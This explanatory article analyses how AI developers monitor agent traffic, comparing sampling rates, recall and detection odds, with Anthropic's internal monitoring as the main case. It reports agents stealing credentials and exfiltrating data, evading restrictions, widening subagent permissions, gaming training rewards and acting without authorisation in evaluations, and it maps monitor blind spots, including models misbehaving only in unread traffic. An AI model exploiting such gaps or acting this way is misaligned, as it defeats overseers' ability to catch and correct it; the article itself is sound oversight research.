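# Monitoring a sample or all of an AI system's traffic

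## What is monitored and what the numbers mean

AI monitoring is the automated reading of a deployed AI model's traffic to find harmful or unauthorised activity. Traffic consists of users' prompts, the model's replies, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, the commands they send to other software (tool calls) and whatever those commands return. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and calls tools as it goes, and a trace is the full record of one conversation or one agent run. A monitor is an automated system that reads traces and flags the ones that look harmful or unauthorised. Its main component is a classifier, a program that turns its input into a score or a verdict.

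Monitoring costs money, so the operator of an AI system has to decide whether to monitor a random sample of the traffic, a part selected as risky, or all of it. How much harm the operator finds depends as much on how well the monitor detects harm as on how much traffic it covers.

### One trace, step by step

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated run in which a user splits a criminal job into small requests, each meant to look harmless on its own. At message 14, the agent drafts an e-mail that tricks people into giving up their passwords. At message 25, it says it will send the e-mail. It receives passwords, logs in with them, and at message 67 says it will mail the stolen data to the attacker's address. Message 68 is the tool call that sends the data.

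A monitor can read such a run at several points. It can check each user message and tool result before the model receives it, and read the model's reasoning text, if there is any. It can hold a tool call for checking before the software executes it, or check a reply before the user sees it. It can also read the whole stored trace after the run ends. The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. That advantage may not last if models learn to hide their reasoning or to reason without visible text, as Shah and Flynn (2026) expect in *Securing the future of AI agents*, an account of Google DeepMind's plans.

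A blocking monitor acts before a reply or tool call takes effect. In the password run, it has to raise the alarm by message 68, on an unfinished trace, while the agent waits. An offline monitor reads traces after the actions have run. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use offline monitoring on their own internal agents, with human reviewers examining what the monitor flags and deciding on a response. Shah and Flynn would keep delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and block in real time where the stakes are particularly high, as with a major cyber attack, because nobody can call back data that has already left. Srikumar and Nguyen's opinion piece *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026) cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Partnership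 on AI warns that real-time monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents.

Sampling suits offline monitors far better than blocking ones. An offline monitor that reads one trace in ten can still be useful, but a blocking monitor that does the same lets the other nine through unexamined. An operator who relies on blocking has therefore, in effect, committed to monitoring all the traffic the block is supposed to cover.

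Whether a monitor "catches" a harmful trace also depends on when it flags it. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested on split-up requests like the one above flagged 94% of harmful traces. But even at the most favorable alarm threshold, its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 43% of harmful traces. Most of the shortfall came from flags that were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

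### Misuse by users and unauthorised action by the model

Monitors look for misuse, in which a person seeks the model's help in doing harm, and for unauthorised action by the model itself, such as a coding agent deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) collects cases of misuse of its Claude models by outside actors from December 2025 to August 2026, with an emphasis on cyber attacks. Shah and Flynn treat internal agents as potential insider threats, like rogue employees, although most of the events that their prototype monitor flagged came from misread instructions or overeagerness rather than hostile intent.

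Prompt injection falls between the two. An outsider hides an instruction in a web page or e-mail and the agent follows it, though the user has done nothing wrong. A monitor that works well on ordinary misuse can do little better than chance here. Pramod and colleagues had one monitor judge the intent behind the tasks in a conversation and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.96 on split-up requests and 0.52 on injections. When they told the monitor to rate only the agent's current action, using the same material, the figures were 0.95 and 0.99. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of harm it was measured on.

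The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as harmful. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses at the first harmful step, Pramod and colleagues count a flag on that trace as a false alarm, because the agent never did anything harmful. On most of the models they tried, monitors that rate actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces. An operator who wants to find malicious accounts might want all of those flags.

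### Estimating how common a problem is, and finding each case

A monitor can be used to estimate how common a problem is, or to find each instance so that somebody can stop it, ban the account or repair the damage. People often confuse these two aims.

Social networks have worked on estimating *prevalence* for years. On Facebook, prevalence is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content; for AI traffic, it is the share of all traces that are harmful. Facebook (2019) compared its method to air-quality monitoring, which samples air to estimate the concentration of a pollutant. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a newer version in which a language model labels the sample, and the result is a daily estimate with a 95% confidence interval. Its prevalence figures correlated only weakly with confirmed user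 reports, so counting complaints is a poor substitute for sampling.

The two aims need different numbers, and a figure that seems to measure one may measure neither. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems detected over 97% of the hate speech it removed before users reported it, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. The company pointed out that this rate does not show how much hate speech it misses. The rate is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech on the site. If a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100, 97 of which its software found first, it can report a rate of 97% after removing only a tenth of the hateful posts.

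Another reason to be careful about applying the social-network method to AI traffic is that it weights posts by audience size. Facebook samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. That works where harm grows with the audience. But an agent run usually has an audience of one, and a random sample of traces is as likely to include a run that wipes a company's database as one that drafts a birthday message.

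### Coverage, recall and the other rates

An invented service handles 10 million traces a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its operator uses a prompted monitor, a general-purpose language model with instructions to judge traces. The monitor flags 80% of the harmful traces it reads and 0.1% of the harmless ones, and each trace costs $0.002 to read. All these figures are illustrative. The false-positive rate is especially demanding. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors at rates of up to 10%, which would mean about a million false alarms a day if this service monitored all its traffic.

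| Quantity | Definition | The invented service, with every trace read |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all traffic that the monitor reads | 100% |
| Recall | Share of harmful traces that the monitor flags, among those it reads | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless traces that the monitor flags, among those it reads | 0.1% |
| Prevalence | Share of all traces that are harmful | 1 in 1,000,000 |
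| Precision | Share of flagged traces that are harmful | about 0.08% |
| End-to-end detection rate | Share of all harmful traces that the monitor flags | 80% |

With every trace read, the last row simply repeats the recall. It stops doing so as soon as the operator reads less. Let H be the number of harmful traces in a day, c the coverage and r the recall. If the operator picks traces at random, a harmful trace has the same chance of selection as any other, so the monitor reads c × H harmful traces on average. It flags a share r of those, which makes r × c × H. Dividing by H gives

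**end-to-end detection rate = coverage × recall**

On the invented service, a random tenth of the traffic contains an average of one harmful trace a day. If the monitor checks only that tenth and flags 80% of the harmful traces in it, it catches on average 8% of all the service's harmful traces (0.1 × 0.8).

The identity holds only if the operator selects traces at random. Otherwise, coverage must be replaced by the share of *harmful* traces that the monitor reads. That share may be much higher than coverage if the operator is good at guessing where the trouble is, or much lower if the trouble is in a product that isn't monitored. The recall used must also be the monitor's recall on the service's own harmful traces. Test results tend to be higher than this. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark scores to overstate real safety, because a real attacker can always come up with something that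 the benchmark lacks.

On an average day, a monitor with 40% recall that reads all the traffic flags 4 of the 10 harmful traces. A monitor with 80% recall that reads a random half of the traffic comes across 5 harmful traces and also flags 4. The end-to-end detection rate is 40% in both cases, even though coverage is 100% in the first and 50% in the second.

At the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, reading all traffic produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, and reading half of it produces about 5,000. Random selection skips harmful traces regardless of their content, whereas a weak classifier will probably miss the same kinds of harm repeatedly, and an attacker who discovers one of those kinds can keep using it.

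An outsider needs to see both factors because they multiply. GovAI asks companies to publish the fraction of model outputs that they monitor and, separately, the fraction of synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions) that the monitoring system passes on to human review. The second figure can be lower than the monitor's own recall, since later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged. Shah and Flynn list coverage, recall and time-to-response as the three measures that Google DeepMind tracks. They describe recall as "the fraction of misaligned behaviors caught", but don't specify whether this is a fraction of all such behaviour or only of the behaviour in traffic that a monitor read. Those totals are very different when coverage is low.

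Precision follows from recall, false-positive rate and prevalence:

**precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))**

*StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, works this out for a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. In its test set, 8.1% of the runs were rogue and precision was about 0.60, so six alarms in ten were real. The paper calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but it looks very high for a service with millions of ordinary users. On the invented service, the same monitor would raise some 560,000 false alarms a day while flagging nine or ten harmful traces. Even the better monitor of the example flags 8 harmful traces among roughly 10,000 harmless ones, or one in 1,250. Random sampling doesn't improve this ratio, because it removes true and false alarms in the same proportion.

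### Why operators sample in the first place

The practice of reading only a fraction of traffic comes from ordinary software engineering, where a trace is the record of one request's path through many machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to record traces. Dapper recorded only some of them to avoid slowing down the services it observed, and its builders were somewhat surprised to find that one request in thousands was enough for many common uses. Network security also uses sampling, and Srikumar and Nguyen mention logging one packet in every thousand.

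A random sample works well for estimating averages, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of traces in the sample and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. If 2% of replies are faulty, a random sample of 10,000 estimates that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence), whether the service handles one million traces a day or ten million. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, part of the documentation for an open standard for monitoring tools, says that in high-volume systems a sampling rate of 1% or lower can represent the other 99% very accurately. It recommends sampling where most traces show healthy traffic with little variation.

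Sentry's *Sampling Strategies*, the documentation of a commercial vendor, describes a crude mechanism in which the software decides once, at the start of a trace, whether to keep it. Dropping a trace therefore loses all its model calls and tool calls. Sentry warns that an operator sampling at 10% misses 90% of agent failures, and it advises customers to keep 100% of agent runs. Sentry has a commercial interest in this advice, but the arithmetic is right. The advice covers only the recording of traces. Having a language model read them is a separate expense, which for the invented service comes to $20,000 a day at full coverage.

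OpenTelemetry also describes a more careful method, tail sampling, in which the software waits until a trace is complete or nearly complete before deciding whether to keep it. It might, for example, keep every trace that contains an error. This helps when failures produce errors, but it would have missed the password-stealing run, since every tool call in that run could succeed without an error message. A random sample of 10,000 traces from the invented service would be more than enough to measure a 2% fault rate, but it would contain only 0.01 harmful traces on average.

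## Working out what a sample will catch

Catching one harmful trace is sometimes enough to lead the operator to a stolen account or a fault in the model. The operator can then close the account or fix the fault and look for other cases. It therefore helps to know how likely a sample is to catch at least one harmful trace in a given time, as well as what share of all harmful traces it will catch.

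### The chance of at least one detection

Let s be the sampling rate, r the monitor's recall and k the number of harmful traces in the period. With random sampling, the chance of catching any one harmful trace is the end-to-end detection rate, sr, and the chance of missing it is 1 − sr. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing all k is (1 − sr)^k. This gives

**chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − sr)^k**

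Vets use the same kind of formula when they test part of a herd to find out whether a disease is present. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists several, all of which allow for a test that misses some infected animals.

The invented service has 10 harmful traces a day and a monitor with 80% recall. At a sampling rate of 1%, sr is 0.008, and the chance of at least one detection in a day is 1 − 0.992^10, or about 8%. Over thirty days, k is 300 and the chance rises to 91%. At full coverage, the chance that the monitor catches nothing on the first day is about one in ten million. To have a 95% chance of at least one detection within a single day, the operator would have to sample about a third of the traffic.

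A sample can have a 91% chance of catching at least one harmful trace and still miss nearly all of them. In those thirty days, the 1% sample catches an average of 2.4 of the 300 harmful traces, while full coverage catches 240. The first harmful trace that the monitor catches is, on average, number 1/(sr) in the sequence, which is the 125th at a sampling rate of 1%, however common or rare the harm is. Missing the 124 before it may not matter much if they are rude replies, but it matters a great deal if they are thefts of customer data.

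The independence assumption overstates the chance of a detection. Suppose the monitor always flags four out of five methods of attack and never flags the fifth, and all the harmful traces come from one attacker who sticks to one method. Recall is still 80% on average across methods, but the chance of a detection in thirty days at 1% sampling falls from 91% to 76%. Monitoring for longer or checking all the traffic can't raise that chance above 80%.

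For an event that happens only once, k is 1, so the chance of detection is sr and doesn't rise with longer monitoring. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, which Anthropic used in April 2026 for one class of its internal traffic, a monitor with 80% recall has a 0.16% chance (one in 625) of catching an agent that wipes a database once.

How useful a sample is therefore depends on whether harmful events repeat. In an April 2026 report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic argues that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once. It reasons that if a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and even then is only about 37% when n is large. In the other 63% of cases, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

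This is weaker support for sampling than it looks, because more than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. If a model with that attack rate attacks at all, it attacks only once about 58% of the time. Repeat attacks are more likely at higher attack rates. Repetition also adds little when the sampling rate is very low. At 0.2% sampling, two attacks give a 0.32% chance of detection.

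Anthropic also compares the gaps in its coverage to a fixed cut in recall, which is equivalent to multiplying s by r. The comparison fails if a model can work out which of its activity nobody reads and misbehave only there. Anthropic concedes that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, but thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit them.

### What a clean sample rules out

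Suppose the operator reads 1% of a day's traffic (100,000 traces), checks the hundred or so alarms by hand and finds that all of them are false. By the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in n random traces, its prevalence is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the chance of a clean sample, which is (1 − p)^n at a true prevalence of p, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, and it is smaller at any higher prevalence.

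For the invented service, 3/n is 3 in 100,000, or 300 harmful traces among the day's 10 million. That figure assumes the monitor recognises every harmful trace it reads. With 80% recall, the clean result is equivalent to a perfect reading of only 80,000 traces, and the limit rises to 375. The service actually has 10 harmful traces a day, so a 1% sample produces no detections on 92% of days. After thirty consecutive clean days, the limit would still be 12.5 a day. One clean day at full coverage is far more informative, because if there were two or more harmful traces, the monitor would have at most a 4% chance of missing them all.

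Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, and regulators require it for setting an upper limit on such risks. The rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, so the 375 should be read as a ceiling, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked, which for a monitor corresponds to recall.

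The rule also shows how little a developer can conclude from testing before release. If a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no harmful behaviour, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 harmful traces a day on the invented service. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that people use language models on such a scale that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

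### Where a sample is enough

Frequent faults are easy to find. If 2% of traces are faulty and the monitor catches 80% of the faulty traces it reads, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in the first 186 traces. A 1% sample of the invented service would contain about 2,000 faulty traces a day, plenty for studying what goes wrong.

Sampling also works for comparing two versions of a model, as long as the fault is common. About 14,000 traces from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 2% to 2.5%, at the usual 5% significance level and with accurate labels. Detecting a rise in harmful traces from one to two per million would take about 24 million traces from each version, which is more than two days of the service's entire traffic.

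*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes Pinterest's daily measurements, which are the best evidence on detecting trends. The company labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in each of three policy areas. When it compares one week with another, it can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence of rule-breaking content, relative to the usual level. Larger samples wouldn't always help, because in many areas borderline labels and shifts in what people post about move the daily figure more than sampling error does.

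When the harm is rare, false alarms distort such estimates more than missed cases do. If both the prevalence and the false-positive rate are 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. On the invented service, an operator who only counted flags would estimate about 1,000 harmful traces per million when the true number is one. A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured prevalence and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate, but it requires a very exact false-positive rate. If the operator believes the rate is 0.101% when it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate is off by about 12 per million, or twelve times the true prevalence. For harm this rare, people have to check the flags before the operator counts them.

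### Messages, traces or accounts

So far the unit of sampling has been the trace. An operator can also sample single messages or whole accounts, and the choice matters a lot when harm is spread over many requests.

The password-stealing run from the previous section is 68 messages long. If the operator picks 1% of all messages at random, the monitor has about a 50% chance of reading at least one message from this run, but it would usually read only one, without the rest of the conversation. It has a one in 10,000 chance of reading both message 14, in which the agent drafts the deceptive e-mail, and message 68, in which the agent sends off the stolen data. If the operator picks 1% of traces instead, the monitor has only a 1% chance of reading the run, but it would then read the whole run. The total amount of text to read is about the same in both cases.

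Message sampling is adequate for what Pramod and colleagues call direct harm, where a single message reveals the harmful intent. It works poorly when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. In one of their harder test sets, every second request is innocent and unrelated to the task, so reading a few neighbouring messages may not help much either.

Sentry's software keeps or drops each agent run whole, which avoids recording only fragments of a run, but a dropped run is harder to replace than an ordinary web request. Sentry says that dropping a request for a list of users loses little information, because the next one is almost identical. Agent runs differ in the tools they call and the choices they make, so a failure in one run may not recur in the next few hundred.

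A compromise is to sample individual actions but have the monitor read each one together with the conversation that led up to it. Anthropic did this for a quarter of the tool-calling steps from its most common internal agent software. Most of those runs contain many steps, so this covered the majority of the material. At that rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of looking at least once at a run with ten such steps. The disadvantage is that the monitor rereads earlier parts of the run each time it checks a later step. For a run of 68 equally long steps, it would read nearly nine times as much text on average as if it read the finished run once, and it still wouldn't see anything that happened after the last step it sampled.

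A monitor that reads a very long trace in one go can overlook a short harmful passage among harmless text. In one of Anthropic's tests, based on 20 transcripts, the detection rate fell from 87% to 32% when 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless text were added before the transcript and another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers this setup less like its real one, in which the monitor runs many times during a transcript. Even so, if an operator chooses whole traces, recall measured on short ones may not hold for long ones.

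Some misuse is visible only across an account's requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that judging a user's history instead of single prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic caught several attacks from compromised accounts or access keys only by looking across many requests over time.

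Randomly sampling traces will almost never catch a campaign spread over many conversations. Suppose an attacker splits a job across 20 conversations from one account, and the monitor needs to see at least five of them to recognise it. If the monitor samples 1% of traces, the chance of seeing five or more is about one in 730,000. If it samples 1% of accounts instead, it has a 1% chance of seeing all 20.

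Account sampling doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can open several accounts. The operator also has to decide how long to follow each sampled account. If it follows the same 1% permanently, it never reads the other 99%. If it draws a new 1% every day, it sees only one day of a campaign that lasts for weeks, unless it can go back to stored traces from earlier days.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

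An operator who knows something about where harm occurs can do much better than a uniform sample. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the traffic into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. Access to tools is an obvious way to divide it, because a model that can only write text can't delete a database. An operator might also set a higher rate for new accounts, or for a model it released last week and knows little about.

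Several rules of this kind are already in use. Sentry's sample code samples 100% of agent runs and 20% of other traffic, and Anthropic sets its rates partly by the agent software and partly by signs of tool use. Grafana, another vendor of monitoring software, sorts traces by features such as service and response code, and keeps at least one trace of each type every 15 minutes. This keeps unusual types of traffic in the sample, but a harmful run that looks like thousands of ordinary ones on those features is no more likely to be kept than they are. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends oversampling categories that are rare but important, such as conversations about mental health crises. For agent tests, it also suggests looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

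Sampling riskier traffic more heavily can greatly raise the chance of catching harm. Suppose that agents able to change data account for 5% of the invented service's traffic but 8 of its 10 daily harmful traces, and that the operator can read 100,000 traces a day. With uniform sampling, as before, it has an 8% chance of catching at least one harmful trace in a day. If 90,000 of the 100,000 traces it reads come from the agents, it reads 18% of their traces and about 0.1% of everything else, and the chance rises to 71%.

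Animal health authorities routinely make this calculation. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* works through an example for this disease of deer, in which 1% of animals are infected and those in a high-risk group are five times as likely to be infected as the rest. Authorities need 50 samples for a 40% chance of detecting the disease if 10% of the samples come from the high-risk group, but only 17 if 80% do.

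Risk-weighted sampling gives every item its own chance of selection. Pinterest multiplies a post's number of views by a risk score from its safety models, and adds a small constant to the score so that every post with views has some chance of being selected. At the same labelling budget, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times as high as in samples weighted by views alone.

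A weighted sample is no longer representative, but the operator can correct for this by weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example above, a trace from the agents stands for between five and six traces, and one from the rest of the traffic for 950. A single harmful trace from the rest would therefore add 950 to the day's estimated total, so the estimate can swing widely. In Pinterest's simulations, moderate weighting by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but very aggressive weighting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. Poor risk scores also made the estimate less precise, although they didn't bias it.

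Bad guesses about risk are more dangerous when the goal is to find cases than when it is to count them. If all 10 harmful traces in the example came from the 95% of traffic that the operator had judged safe, the operator's chance of detecting at least one in a day would be 0.8%, about a tenth of what a uniform sample offers. Vets can draw on decades of research to judge risk. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes the method as based on risk factors that scientists have documented and quantified. AI operators have much less evidence. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August 2026 all happened on traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%.

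Reviewers can direct a search without naming the harm in advance. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent actions and picks out those that are common in one group and unusual in the others, while trying to keep the selection varied. In a test where the target behaviour made up 1.1% of actions, a reviewer using this method would have met the first case at the fourth action, compared with the 91st in random order. The comparison between groups is essential, because selecting for variety alone did worse than chance on two of the test sets. The method also needs a suitable group for comparison. If every group shares the same bad behaviour, that behaviour won't stand out.

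An operator can combine the two approaches by putting most of the budget where it expects trouble and sampling everything else at a uniform rate, even a low one. Sampling at a low rate won't find a rare event quickly, but it can reveal a common problem in a place nobody thought to watch.

### Days to the first detection

With random sampling, the average number of traces a monitor reads before its first detection doesn't depend on the sampling rate. On the invented service, the monitor reads an average of 1.25 million traces, at a cost of $2,500, whether that takes a few hours or several months. A lower rate reduces the daily cost but delays the first detection, and harmful traces continue to pass in the meantime.

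The table shows how many whole days pass before the chance of at least one detection reaches 95%, for a service with 10 million traces a day and a monitor with 80% recall.

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful trace a day (1 in 10 million) | 10 a day (1 in a million) | 100 a day (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,871 days | 188 days | 19 days |
| 1% | 373 days | 38 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 36 days | 4 days | 1 day |
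| 100% | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |

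## How much agent traffic Anthropic and OpenAI read

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models as agents for internal work, which according to GovAI includes safety research and training new models. An agent doing this work could sabotage the research meant to reveal its faults, so both companies have other AI models review the agents' transcripts afterwards. Anthropic reads all of one class of internal traffic and samples others at rates as low as one item in 5,000. OpenAI said in a March 2026 post that its internal coding-agent monitor had 99.9% coverage.

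### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes its monitoring as of mid-July. ai.rud.is summarises the rates as follows.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completion only | 5% |
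| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A completion is what the model writes in one step, and extended thinking is the reasoning it writes before its answer or action. The prompt is everything the model is given at that step: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

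The completion-only monitor therefore receives an agent's reasoning and actions, but not the requests the agent was given. It can detect reasoning about how to get around a restriction. It cannot easily judge whether a deletion was authorised, because any permission would be in the prompt. With a prompt injection, it receives the agent's response but not the web page or e-mail that contained the instruction.

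A monitor that reads prompts as well as completions rereads the earlier steps each time. If it did this at every step of a 68-step run, it would read about 34 times as much text as a monitor that reads only completions. The true ratio is higher because prompts also contain tool results, which can be long. The cost of this extra reading is probably the main reason Anthropic reads all of one class of traffic without prompts but only a quarter of another class with them.

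The other differences in the table seem to reflect risk. "Impactful" tool calls are presumably those that can change or delete something, and they get the highest rate of any traffic that Opus 4.8 reads. Traffic with no sign of tool use gets the lowest, which makes sense for a model that can only write text. The 0.2% rate is harder to justify by risk. It applies to tool-using traffic outside the better-covered classes, which probably includes unusual and home-made agents, the ones Anthropic knows least about.

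This kind of monitoring was fairly new. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described offline monitoring of its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent. By April it was using the 25% and 0.2% rates, and neither had changed by July.

The table doesn't give enough information to calculate Anthropic's overall coverage. The classes overlap, so both monitors may read the same step from a common coding agent, and the table omits the size of each class. If impactful coding calls made up 60% of the traffic, other tool use 30% and everything else 10%, Opus 4.8 would sample about 15% of it. If the shares were 20%, 50% and 30%, it would sample about 5%.

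ai.rud.is does give one overall figure, which is that roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point. This can be higher than 25% because each sampled step brings the earlier ones with it. If every step of a run is eligible and the monitor samples a quarter of them, it will read on average 54% of a five-step run at least once, 72% of a ten-step run and 96% of a run with 68 steps. A figure of about half is therefore lower than one would expect if most of the text came from long coding runs. Much of it may come from short runs, from runs with few impactful calls, or from software that Anthropic samples at a lower rate.

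### The chance of reading a harmful act

Sampling single steps together with their history also improves the odds of catching a harmful agent at low sampling rates. Suppose Anthropic samples the 0.2% class in this way. If an agent wipes a database in the last step of its run, the chance that the monitor reads that step is 0.2%. If the agent continues for another 99 steps, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading the deletion, either directly or in the history of a later step. At a sampling rate of 0.02%, that chance is 2%. The earlier estimate of a one in 625 chance of catching such an agent, which allowed for 80% recall, is therefore too low unless the agent stops straight after the damage.

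In the August report, Anthropic extends its argument that repeated attempts to cause harm would probably expose a harmful model. It claims that such a model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would occur in monitored traffic, that monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that the company would then probably prevent the harm. Anthropic limits this argument to reversible harm and relies on other arguments for cases such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

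Every link in this chain has to hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold 66% of the time. The claim that monitoring would catch at least one attempt also depends heavily on where the model makes its attempts. With 80% recall, independent attempts and only one chance of being sampled for each, a 95% chance of at least one detection takes:

- 2 attempts where the monitor reads everything
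- 14 attempts at a sampling rate of 25%
- 74 attempts at 5%
- 1,871 attempts at 0.2%
- 18,722 attempts at 0.02%

A model that makes a dozen attempts through a common coding agent is therefore quite likely to be caught, while one doing the same in the 0.2% class will probably go unnoticed unless its runs are long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a single detection would be enough, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour in its models, and a dangerous kind would have to look different to alert anyone. If a reviewer mistakes the first sign of sabotage for ordinary overeagerness, the company has to wait for another.

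Besides offline monitoring, Anthropic uses sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or blocking classifiers for the most autonomous internal uses of agents, and automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. These safeguards can stop an action that a 0.2% sample would miss, but they cover only the agents and code changes that go through them, so they don't make a low sampling rate safe everywhere.

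### From a flag to a human reader

After the monitors flag traces, further automated filters remove likely false alarms, and about 50 traces a week go to human reviewers who work on AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model works against them. ai.rud.is doesn't give the number of flags before filtering. On the invented service, a monitor that read everything would raise about 70,000 false alarms a week, and the filters would have to discard more than 99.9% of its flags to get down to 50.

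The filters and the reviewers can both lose harmful traces that the monitor caught, so the formula for the end-to-end detection rate needs two more factors:

**share of harmful traces that people recognise = coverage × recall × share that survives the filters × share that reviewers recognise**

Multiplying 25% coverage, 80% recall and 90% for each of the last two factors gives about 16%. Before the August report, GovAI complained that Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reached a human. GovAI also wants companies to publish the share that reviewers then escalate.

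Anthropic has reported some evidence that reviewers dismiss correct flags, though in a different setting. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its statement of 31 August, describes automated checks on the environments it uses to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The checks flagged environments that let models earn the reward by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

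A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the monitoring of Anthropic's agents. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several that were new to Anthropic, some of which the company has since fixed. A test like this can help improve a monitor, but it doesn't measure its detection rate on ordinary traffic.

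*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists four kinds of misbehaviour found by the monitoring. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, as did cases of agents giving wider permissions to subagents they had started. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

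Even these low rates can mean many cases at scale. Among 10 million completions, a rate just under 0.01% means almost 1,000 cases, and a rate just under 0.0002% almost 20. The true rates will be higher if the monitor misses some cases. Finding no malicious actions is stronger evidence the more completions the monitor read. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 0.0002% with 95% confidence takes 1.5 million completions without a single case if recall is perfect, and about 1.9 million if it is 80%. Recall could be much lower than 80% for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately does poor work can look just like one that lacks the ability.

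### Evaluations and the changes after July

Despite the rates above, Anthropic's monitoring had a large gap in evaluations, the tests that it and outside organisations run on models before release. Anthropic says in its August statement that its work on monitoring internal agents had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. During the summer, Claude models without their usual cyber safeguards took unauthorised actions on real computer systems in evaluations run by outside organisations.

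A commentator at ai.rud.is claims that these cyber incidents all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. This fits Anthropic's admission that it monitored only a sample of the traffic from most evaluations, but the August statement doesn't give a rate. According to the statement, the incidents happened in a third-party environment and in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, whereas the table describes Anthropic's internal traffic, so the 0.2% class may not have included the institute's tests. The figure is best treated as one commentator's reading until Anthropic confirms it.

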